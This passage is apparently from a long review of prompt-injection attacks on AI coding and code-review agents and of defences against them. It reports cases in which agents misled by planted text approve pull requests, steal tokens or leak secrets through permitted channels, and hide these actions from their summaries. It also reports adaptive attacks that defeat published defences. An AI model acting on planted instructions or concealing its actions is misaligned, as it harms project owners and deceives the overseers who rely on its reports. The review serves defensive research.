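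The researchers found no easy setting that prevents corrupted verdicts while still letting the agent review outsiders' work. A project can have a person check what the agent approves, or let the agent advise but not merge. In the second case, a misleading review can still influence the maintainer who reads it. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run doesn't prevent corrupted verdicts, because approval doesn't restrict the agent or remove injected instructions from the text it reads.

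### What simulated tests missed

Most earlier tests of prompt injection ran in simulators, where the agent calls imitation tools and a program supplies the replies. Simulators are cheaper and faster than live tests but model only part of the system. Isbarov and colleagues checked how well three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predict what happens on a real runner.

The researchers wrote ten attack tasks. Six depended on things that exist only on a live runner, such as the stored token. Two were expected to succeed in a simulator but fail on a live runner, because the runner hides a secret or blocks a connection. The last two were controls that a simulator can represent properly. Combining the ten attacks with five models and two ordinary agent tasks gave 100 combinations. The researchers could compare 69 of them across all three simulators and the live system.

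Fourteen of the 69 attacks worked in the live tests. AgentDojo missed ten of them (71.4%), and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen, mainly because the simulators' imitation shell contains no credentials. A model may follow the planted instruction and look for the token, but the shell returns nothing, so the simulator records a failed attack. A developer reading that score would wrongly conclude that the model had resisted the instruction.

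The 71.4% is not an estimate of AgentDojo's general error rate, because the researchers chose most of the tasks for details that simulators leave out. AgentDojo's designers also did not build it to imitate GitHub's runners. The figure is based on only fourteen real successes, so its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 88%.

The number of real successes fell from 80 to 14 between versions. In June, the researchers reported that 80 of the 100 combinations had worked live. They later left out 31 combinations, but that alone cannot explain the drop, so they must also have revised the live results. AgentDojo's miss rate barely moved, from 71.2% to 71.4%, but the earlier version made these attacks seem far more likely to succeed.

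Simulators can also report attacks that would fail in practice. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate possible attacks. One was to plant instructions in the error messages of a failed test, so that an agent repairing the code would move a release label to an unreviewed version. The attack worked in all five live runs from the repository owner's account. The agent never started when the attack came from an outsider's account, because GitHub omits information the workflow needs if the pull request comes from an outsider's fork.

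In a post from around July 2026, *We cannot simulate AI security research*, the GitInject team describes how it found the stored-token attack. On the first attempt, the agent looked for the token in the usual place and didn't find it. On the second, it found the token elsewhere and tried to send it to an outside website, but the firewall blocked the request. The third attempt worked because the agent posted the token in a GitHub comment, as in Comment and Control. Reading the workflow file alone would have shown that the job had a token, but not whether the agent could reach it or get it out.

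The post also argues that most reported vulnerabilities in AI workflows would not work in practice. An attacker has to be able to start the workflow, get text to the model, deceive it and then find a credential that can do real damage. The team applies this criticism to the hundreds of vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues found, because they found them by analysing workflow files rather than by attacking live repositories. This is a good reason to treat such counts as an upper estimate, but the team did not run those workflows either, so its "most" is a judgement.

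### How much five runs can show

Every combination of attack, workflow and model in GitInject either succeeded five times out of five or failed five times out of five, but five runs are too few to measure rare events. Isbarov and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates compatible with a small sample. If an attack never succeeds in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. For five runs this is 3.84/8.84, so an attack that failed every time could have a true success rate as high as 43.4%. By the same calculation, an attack that always worked could have a true rate as low as 56.6%.

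This matters most for the two models that resisted instruction files. By the same formula, the upper limit would fall below 5% only after 73 failed attacks in a row. Even a 5% success rate may be too high for a reviewer that anyone can use, since an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in fourteen independent attempts. The runs also tested only particular attacks, so a failed attack does not show that the workflow is safe from others.

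### Who is exposed today

The tests rely on a stranger's pull request starting the agent automatically, which usually doesn't happen by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, whoever triggers a run must have write access to the repository unless the operator makes an exception. In public repositories, the example review workflow does not run on pull requests from strangers' forks, because GitHub withholds the secrets it needs. OpenAI's *Codex action* also checks for write access unless the operator adds other users. GitHub's default token for pull requests from forks is read-only, as Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* points out, so stealing it would not let an outsider change the project.

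Isbarov and colleagues call fully automatic review of outsiders' work a widely used setting, but their team's post says that "almost nobody" turns it on. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of agent workflows started by issues or comments restrict who may trigger them and 15% do not, which fits the post better. Under the default setting, a maintainer with write access can still ask the agent to review a stranger's pull request. The agent then reads the same planted text, this time with access to the project's secrets.

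Vendors have also changed the software. In April 2026, mahangu (2026), a contributor to Anthropic's component, wrote in *fix* that the component already replaced a pull request's main CLAUDE.md with the version from the project's own branch before starting the agent. It did not replace copies in subfolders, and mahangu proposed that it should. If the main file is now protected, the CLAUDE.md attacks may fail on current versions, even with models that obeyed them in the study. Isbarov and colleagues do not discuss this change.

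Anthropic made a similar fix involving a file that connects the agent to extra tools. A pull request could supply its own version of this file and so run an attacker's code on the runner. Version 1.0.74 takes the file from the project's existing branch instead, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws. Projects that follow the component's latest release received the fix automatically, but those that pinned an older version have to update it themselves (OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q*, 2026). Google also tightened the rules for when Gemini CLI trusts a project's folder in unattended runs, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) warns that the change may break some existing workflows.

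## Defences that work through the prompt

Prompt-level defences leave the agent's token and tools as they are and try to make the model ignore planted instructions.

### How each defence works

The simplest defence is a guardrail prompt, a warning in the system prompt that the material under review may contain instructions and that the model should not follow them. Google's fix after Comment and Control was of this kind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces such warnings back to the GPT-3.5 era, when developers added short prohibitions to their prompts and attackers soon learned to plant text that reversed them. A later variant, prompt sandwiching, repeats the operator's task after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Both defences are just more text, which competes with the attacker's text for influence over the model.

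Spotlighting marks text according to where it came from. Typically the software puts delimiters around untrusted text and uses the system prompt to instruct the model to treat everything between them as material to examine. Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks the trusted text instead. According to David C, Microsoft found that such marking makes injection harder, and even wrapping untrusted text in XML tags can help. The software has to mark untrusted text from every source that can reach the model.

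Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's instructions outrank any instructions in the data. They generate examples in which the data contains an attack and train the model to continue its original task. Every product built on the model benefits without extra work by the operator. But an agent can still load an instruction file from a pull request at the same rank as the operator's instructions.

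A classifier is a second model, usually a small one, that reads the agent's input or output and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Microsoft (2026) recommends its own classifier, Prompt Shields, for checking the tool descriptions that an agent reads. Attackers can also use these descriptions, because a tool's owner can change them after a user has approved the tool (Microsoft, 2025). A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent text. This could be a problem for a project that makes security software, because its genuine pull requests may well discuss attacks.

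### The Azure DevOps flaw

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code and for building and releasing software. Microsoft also supplies a connector that lets AI agents use the service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. With the connector, an agent can read pull requests, run release jobs and open pages of a project's wiki, using the credentials of whoever is running the agent.

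On 21 July 2026 the security firm Manifold Security published a flaw that its researcher Francisco Rosales had demonstrated in this connector. *Invisible Ink* (2026), an article from the security vendor Secure.com, explains that Microsoft had added spotlighting to the tools that return wiki pages and the output of automated jobs, but not to the tool that returns pull request descriptions. The connector passes on HTML comments in a description word for word, so a reviewer agent would receive a stranger's hidden text with no marker around it.

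In Manifold's demonstration, a developer asked an agent to review a pull request. The hidden text led the agent to approve the request, start a release job in a different project, read a confidential wiki page and paste its contents into a comment the attacker could see. The text also included an instruction to leave all of this out of the agent's summary. The attack worked on both agents Manifold tried, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

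The attacker had no rights in the second project, but the developer did, and the agent acted with the developer's permissions, as Underhill also stresses in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (2026). People who review code often have access to more projects than the people whose code they review, so an attacker gains a lot by using a reviewer's permissions. The developer could have made every request the agent made, so Azure DevOps had no basis for refusing any of them.

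Microsoft's security team acknowledged the report. When Secure.com's article appeared on 22 July, Microsoft had not released a fix.

The agents never saw markers around the description, so the demonstration does not show whether markers would have stopped the attack. It does show how easily a developer can miss a tool that needs them. Someone at Microsoft had to remember every tool that returns text from outsiders, and will have to check again whenever the connector gains a tool. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem with its list of forbidden files. The markers on the wiki tool made no difference because the attacker's instructions were in the description, and the wiki page was what the attacker wanted to steal.

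### When the attacker knows the defence

Developers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because a serious attacker will study the defence and rewrite the attack until it works. They tested twelve published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to break its own rules.

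Much of the attacking was automated. In the search method, a language model suggests changes to the attack text, and the most successful versions go on to the next round. In the reinforcement learning method, the attacking model itself learns from each score. The researchers also ran a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants.

The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded against nine of the defences aimed at prompt injection. The researchers tested the defences on different tasks and warn that the rates may not be comparable. For StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make the model produce a set phrase, which is much less than stealing a token.

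| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the operator's task | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

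Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, in as little as 1% of attempts against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate against it.

In the attacks that succeeded against the specially trained models, most of the planted text imitated system messages, which those models had learned to prioritise. A successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the harmful step as something the agent had to do before completing the user's task, so repeating the task did not help. Text that got past the classifiers often read like a routine office procedure.

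MELON runs the agent a second time with the harmless task of summarising the material its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from that material and not from the user. Attackers got round MELON with text that took effect only during the real task.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers favourable conditions, including plenty of computing power and, when they attacked classifiers, a confidence score after each attempt. A stranger on GitHub gets much less feedback from the target. But anyone can copy a public repository's workflow file and rehearse the attack in private, as Khan did with Cline's, then send the real project a single pull request that already works.

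Despite these results, the researchers think classifiers are worth having, since they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

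The competition had 41 scenarios, 15 of them for coding agents, including some modelled on pull request review. Each scenario began partway through an agent's task and gave the participant one place to plant text, such as a code comment, a settings file or a pull request description. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

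Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, with 8.5%. Across all models, the success rate was 2.51% against coding agents, 3.13% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 4.82% against agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

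These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, partly because they count every attempt, including rough drafts that participants later improved. Counting scenarios instead makes the models look weaker. In the final results, participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. A model's score on a hard science test correlated only weakly with its attack rate (r = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. On BIPIA, an older benchmark that Isbarov and colleagues cite, the more capable models were even easier to mislead. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

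Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on other models. The researchers took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, built on the claim that the model was inside a simulation, needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

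Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single planted text, because participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew which action to aim for. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them weaker. The results provide less evidence about corrupted verdicts, because only two scenarios judged an attack purely by what the agent wrote. In others, though, the harmful action could itself be an approval.

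Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The figures above come from the first round, and several of the models tested in it now have successors.

### How repeated attempts add up

A low attack success rate protects an operator less than it seems to if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

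The competition's rate for coding agents gives p = 0.0251. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.9749^10, or about 22%. It passes 50% at the 28th attempt and reaches 92% after 100. At Opus 4.5's overall rate of 0.5%, the attacker needs 139 attempts for a better than even chance. Cutting the success rate to a fifth therefore means the attacker needs about five times as many attempts.

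The 92% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not quite independent. If half of all projects were immune to an attacker's methods and each attempt on the other half succeeded 5.02% of the time, the average success rate would still be 2.51%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen project succeeds would be only about 50%. An attacker who learns from each failure would raise the chance of success.

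Superalign reports Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have made success practically certain. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk here, though repeated attempts still more than quadrupled the attacker's success rate. With the safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts, with or without the safeguards.

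An attacker who can exchange several messages with the agent may succeed even more often. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack took several turns. Jailbreaks are not prompt injections, but some reviewer agents also answer comments, which lets an outsider continue the exchange.

David C recommends that operators keep detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine their text and a failed tool call can reveal an early attempt. A stranger who opened a hundred suspicious pull requests would probably also attract attention. Logs don't help if the attacker has already tested the text on a private copy of the system.

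### Newer models

AI developers publish some of their own measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It reports that adaptive prompt injection in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

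If the 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is instead the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, the model is far safer.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But progress has been uneven, and on tests of coding safety Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to the blogger cozypet, Opus 4.8 was easier to mislead than Opus 4.7 when Anthropic tested the models without safeguards, and the protective software around the model made up the difference. An operator who upgrades the model without using that software could be less protected than before.

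Anthropic's Boris Cherny called the later Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. Cherny said that the success rate of injections falls to about zero when developers combine the model's training with probes, which look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity, and Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting that lets the agent work without asking the user to approve each step. This is the best result that any developer has described here. However, most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also started with rates near zero, so the strength of this result depends largely on how hard the testers tried to get past all three layers at once.

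Companies are difficult to compare because they publish different data and their models change quickly. According to VentureBeat, in early 2026 Anthropic published success rates for up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI and Google did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September, less than three months after Fable 5.

### The case for using them anyway

Models have become much harder to mislead. Isbarov and colleagues cite a 2024 result from the simulator InjecAgent, in which agents running on GPT-4 followed 24% of planted instructions. In Gray Swan's competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against the best model. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement is probably real, because the competition's participants could revise their attacks and were competing for prize money.

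These defences are also easy to adopt. An operator can switch to a better-trained model, and a developer can add markers or a classifier without redesigning the agent. Prompt-level defences usually leave the agent with everything it needs to review code, whereas removing its shell stops it from running tests. Even an operator who plans to restrict the agent's authority has little reason to leave them out.

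The strongest argument for training, markers and classifiers is that they can make an agent's review more accurate, because they reduce the chance that the model will obey an instruction to overlook a flaw. Taking away the agent's token does not do this. For an agent that only posts comments, a corrupted verdict is the main danger, so these may be the most useful defences it has.

Even here these defences are limited, because an attacker doesn't always need an instruction. A code comment may state that a dangerous function is safe. A marker can show that a stranger wrote the comment, but the model still has to work out whether the comment is true. A reviewer can't ignore everything strangers write, since that is what it has to review.

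In the National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article, David C calls models inherently confusable but accepts that these measures can make attacks less likely. He is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he tells buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The newer results do not refute him, since he doubts that anyone can eliminate the risk, not that developers can reduce it. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, also call for defences in the whole system as well as in the model. How low the attack success rate must be depends on what the agent can do. A project might accept one misleading comment in a thousand reviews, but not one stolen publishing token.

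## Allowlists of tools, commands, destinations and people

An allowlist still blocks forbidden actions after planted text has misled the model, because ordinary software enforces it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file affects what the model tries to do but doesn't change which actions the software allows.

Allowlists are also easier to audit than models. A maintainer can read the list in a settings file, but can't inspect a model to find out which injected instructions it will follow. However, the software checks only whether a request matches the list, not what the request is for, so a permitted item can serve a purpose that nobody meant to permit.

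| List of | What the software checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The tool's name | What the agent does with the tool |
| Shell commands | The text of the command | What the program does once it runs |
| Network destinations | The server's name, and sometimes the path or type of request | What information the request conveys |
| Argument values | The details of one call, such as a pull request's number | Arguments without a rule, and free text such as a comment |
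| People | The account that started the run | Who wrote the text the agent reads |

### Tools and commands

An operator of Claude Code can ban a tool by name, and the software then doesn't offer it to the model. Bans override permissions, so an operator who bans a whole family of commands can't accidentally allow one of them with a narrower rule. Anthropic responded to Comment and Control by blocking a single tool, which was the reverse of an allowlist because everything else stayed available.

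Even a short allowlist can permit too much. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, the security researcher RyotaK (2026) examined the workflow that Anthropic used to sort issues in Claude Code's own repository. The workflow permitted one shell command and five GitHub tools, and only one of the six could change anything. The agent needed that tool to update issues as it sorted them, but the tool can also rewrite an issue's public description, so a misled agent could use it to publish the project's secrets.

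The agent could reach those secrets because Claude Code also ran some read-only shell commands that the workflow's list didn't mention. Anthropic builds this set of commands into the software. Operators can forbid individual commands or require approval for them, but a maintainer who audits only the workflow's list won't know the set exists.

Removing the shell stopped the thefts that Isbarov and colleagues tested, but a reviewer that runs tests needs a shell. An operator can instead permit only a list of commands that look safe. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes how the security firm bypassed such lists in three popular agents, which it did not name because the vendors were still dealing with its reports. (RCE stands for remote code execution, running code of one's choice on someone else's machine.) The agents checked which program the model called but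 not all of the program's options, and some options of common developer programs start another program or write a file. A single prompt was enough to make each agent run the researchers' code.

One of the three vendors had blocked the best-known dangerous options, but the researchers found others it had missed. Another had replaced the list with ready-made tools that built each command from the model's input, and the researchers supplied a search term that the underlying program treated as an option. Trail of Bits calls lists of safe commands "fundamentally flawed" unless the agent also runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and servers a program can reach, whatever options it is given. It considers ready-made tools better than a list of commands but weaker than a sandbox.

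Hardy's objection to checking file names applies here too, since the author of a command list is unlikely to foresee every dangerous option.

Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". A ban on a program matches the way the model usually writes the command, so the program may still run if the model writes it differently. Claude Code does catch some workarounds, because it requires permission for each command in a chain and asks the user about any command it can't parse. On a runner, though, no user is there to answer. One of Claude Code's modes then refuses the command, while another runs it without asking, so an operator has to check the mode as well as the list.

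Precise matching wouldn't solve everything either, because a pull request can change the tests that a permitted command runs.

### Destinations

An allowlist of destinations is meant to keep secrets from leaving the runner after an agent has found them. GitHub's firewall for Copilot code review allows it to reach GitHub and, by default, common sources of software packages. An operator can add a whole domain, including its subdomains, or a web address for only part of a site. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which could alert a maintainer to an attack.

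The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell, not tools connected through the Model Context Protocol or programs that run while the operator's workflow prepares the machine. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic from shell commands through a proxy, a separate program that permits or refuses each connection. The proxy decides based on the server name the command gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox may be able to disguise a forbidden destination as a permitted one. It also warns that permitting a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, as happened in Comment and Control. Operators who need stronger protection can install a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

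Some products also restrict the type of request. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits an agent to three types that normally fetch information rather than submit it. This blocks the obvious ways of uploading a file. But each request still reveals to the server which page the agent asked for, and a flaw in Claude Code shows that this can be enough to leak a secret.

Anthropic had pre-approved huggingface.co, where members of the public can publish AI models, for Claude Code's web-fetching tool. According to the advisory text in GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the approval covered every page on the site, including attacker-controlled repositories. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker who had misled the agent could have it encode a secret in its choice of files to fetch, then recover the secret from the download counts.

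Each request went to an approved site and only fetched a file, so a scanner looking for tokens in outgoing traffic would probably have found nothing. The operator's list of permitted tools didn't help, because Anthropic's built-in approval overrode it. The security firm Novee reported the flaw, which has a severity of 6.5 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) classifies it partly as a "Permissive List of Allowed Inputs".

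Claude Code's rules for this tool still match only the server's name, according to Anthropic's current documentation, so an operator who approves another site where strangers can publish may open a similar channel. GitHub's firewall allows an entry to cover only part of a site, which would be safer if strangers can't publish in that part.

### People

A project can also restrict who may start the agent, but the agent will still read outsiders' text once a maintainer requests a review of their work. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* has separate lists for adding trusted users and automated accounts, but OpenAI also tells operators in the documentation to clean the text of pull requests and look for hidden comments.

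Anthropic's Claude Code Action had a similar check, but it let through every GitHub App. An App is an automated account that usually connects outside software to GitHub. Anyone can create one, and RyotaK pointed out that an App can open issues and pull requests in public repositories where nobody has installed it. A stranger could therefore use an App to start the agent and supply the text it read. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account was human, but the mode that ran a fixed task automatically did not.

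The component could read and change the project's code by default, so a successful attacker could take over the repository. Anthropic also ran such a workflow in the component's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the component there and then reached the projects that used it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing Apps by default.

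RyotaK also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent. The documentation called this setting risky, but many projects had copied the example. RyotaK reports that attackers exploited variants of this mistake before the findings became public in June. Anthropic rated the findings 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800.

Checking the account that starts a run does not stop someone else from changing the text the agent reads. RyotaK showed that an attacker who had gained permission to edit issues could change a maintainer's issue before the agent read it. Anthropic responded by making the component ignore text edited after the triggering event. But in August, Jha reported in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that the component could take its cutoff time from a later event than the one it had authorised, which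 let a user without write access add text to a maintainer's run.

### Argument values and the June 2026 audit

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to the programs that carry them out. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic looked for whether the software checks the particular values in a tool call before carrying it out, and refuses the call if the check fails.

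By default, all three control which tools the model can use, but none checks whether the values are authorised. Mellafe Zuvic calls the first kind of control "capability gating". The framework only exposes some tools and withholds others. It passes no unforgeable reference to a resource, so these are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.

LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks that the input has the right form, and runs it. A developer can require a person to approve the call, but this is not the default. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the framework returns an error to the model but doesn't treat the call as a security event.

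Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions, and the merchant can further restrict the agent's key. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or web address the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote servers, which may make additional checks.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's money. The merchant was simulated, and a fixed tool call stood in for a misled model's output. The call named an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out because the tool existed and the account number had the right format.

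Mellafe Zuvic criticises the frameworks for running the call when nobody has supplied a list of allowed accounts, but does not describe this as a vulnerability in the frameworks. LangChain's developers can't know which accounts a particular shop uses, so someone at the shop has to supply the list. Running the call without one matters more for developers who choose cheaper models. In Mellafe Zuvic's sandboxed tests of 27 models, planted instructions led twelve cheaper models to attempt an unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Individual models varied widely within both groups.

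The same gap can affect code review. A framework may check that a pull request ID is numeric, but not that it identifies the pull request under review. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, a rule limiting the agent to the project under review would have blocked the release job in the other project, but not the approval, because the agent approved the pull request it was supposed to review.

### ScopeGate's checks and results

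Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and decides whether each call may proceed. It uses no language model, and it checks each call in this order:

1. The tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. If the policy lists permitted values for an argument, the value in the call must be one of them. The attacker's account fails here because it is not on the merchant's list.
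3. For a payment or refund, the amount *a* must be an ordinary finite number with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the operator's ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key, the application must have supplied one. This is a label that lets a payment system recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. ScopeGate permits the call only if it has passed every check that applies. If an error occurs at any point, ScopeGate refuses the call.

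Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed test cases against it, including misspelt tool names, account numbers with invisible characters, and strange amounts. None got through. The tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. The special value "not a number" is never greater than any number, so the prototype let it pass. The current version accepts an amount only if it is within the range.

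In an adaptive test, the language model GLM-5.2 tried to get past ScopeGate over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In separate tests with simulated payments, three models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test.

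These results are more reliable than a similar score for a prompt-level defence would be, because ScopeGate always returns the same decision for the same call, context and policy. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a failed attempt. But 40 rounds with one attacking model could easily miss a programming error like the one in the prototype, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would obstruct ordinary work.

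ScopeGate also depends on where its policy comes from. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that it stay fixed during the conversation. Otherwise, planted text that led the model to name the attacker's account could also lead it to add that account to the list. The rule also covers policies written before the agent starts, so an operator could not ask a coding assistant to draft one. A reviewer agent also shouldn't load its policy from the pull request's version of the repository, because a stranger could have edited it there.

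Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate on payments, not code review. A merchant can list the accounts that should receive money, and an operator can list the repository and pull request an agent may comment on. But the operator can't list the correct comments in advance. A review tool has to accept both approval and rejection, so a check on values would let a corrupted verdict through.

### When a list of values comes close to a capability

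An allowlist can limit an agent's authority almost as tightly as a capability would. Suppose a trusted program reads the pull request's number from GitHub's event and allows the agent to comment only on that pull request during that run. Planted text may cause the model to name a different pull request, but the software will refuse the call. If the operator instead approved all 200 of an organisation's repositories for every run, an attacker could use planted text to direct the agent to any of them.

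Anthropic took a step in this direction after RyotaK reported that a command for displaying issues also accepted outside web addresses, through which secrets could leak. It put the command behind a small program that accepts only a single issue number. According to RyotaK's account, the program checks only for digits, so the agent can still request any issue. A rule that accepted only the issue under discussion would be closer to a capability.

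*Agenra* (2026) presents a more general system, in which an application sets rules for one user's task and a separate monitor checks each tool call against them. The agent can propose calls, but it can't change the rules, add permitted values or approve its own requests. However, the monitor can't enforce a rule that the application's developers forgot to write. ScopeGate has a similar gap, since its second check covers only the arguments that the policy mentions. By contrast, when an operator forgets to grant a capability, somebody will probably notice, because the agent can't do something it needs to do.

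Another difference is that the broad credentials still exist behind the check. ScopeGate protects an operator only if every call with an outside effect goes through it, and an agent with a shell may find another route to the same token. The checking software can also have bugs. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run arbitrary commands. If the agent's token worked for only one pull request, an attacker who got past the checks would gain much less.

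## What object-capability research proves about confused deputies

A token that worked for only one pull request would come close to a capability in Hardy's sense. Since Hardy wrote, researchers have worked out what a capability system must guarantee and proved which attacks it stops. Capabilities prevent the trick that worked on Tymshare's compiler, but they leave other confused deputy attacks possible, including one that closely resembles misleading a code reviewer.

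### Access lists and capabilities

Most computer systems use access lists, which allow or deny a request based on who is making it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) shows the weakness of this with a word processor. When a user saves a document, the operating system checks that the user may write to that file, but it has no way to check whether the user asked for the write. The word processor could also erase the user's other files, because the operating system treats the program's requests as the user's own.

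In a capability system, the user picks the document with the same clicks as before, in a dialog box run by the operating system, which opens the file and gives the word processor a handle to it. Because the word processor starts with no other access, it could ruin that document, but it couldn't read or change any other file or send the contents over the internet.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although computer scientists often learn to see them as two views of one table. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. An access list is a column, stored with the resource, and a set of capabilities is a row, stored with the program. But the table is a snapshot that leaves out the rules for changing it, and it doesn't show how a program refers to a resource. A capability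 points from the program to the resource, so it also identifies which resource the program wants. An access list points from the resource to the user, so the program must identify the resource another way, such as by file name.

GitHub works in the first way. An agent's tool identifies a pull request by its number and sends a token with that number. Anyone can type the number, and the same token usually works for many pull requests.

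### The seven properties

Miller and colleagues compare security systems by seven properties. The object-capability model, in which a capability is a reference to an object in a running system, has all of them.

| Property | Meaning | Access lists | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No designation without authority | A reference to a resource always carries the authority to use it | Impossible | Yes |
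| B. Dynamic subject creation | A program can start other programs, each with its own separate authority | Not in practice | Yes |
| C. Subject-aggregated authority management | Each program manages the authority it holds, instead of an owner editing a list for each resource | Not in practice | Yes |
| D. No ambient authority | A program has to select which authority it is using | No | Yes |
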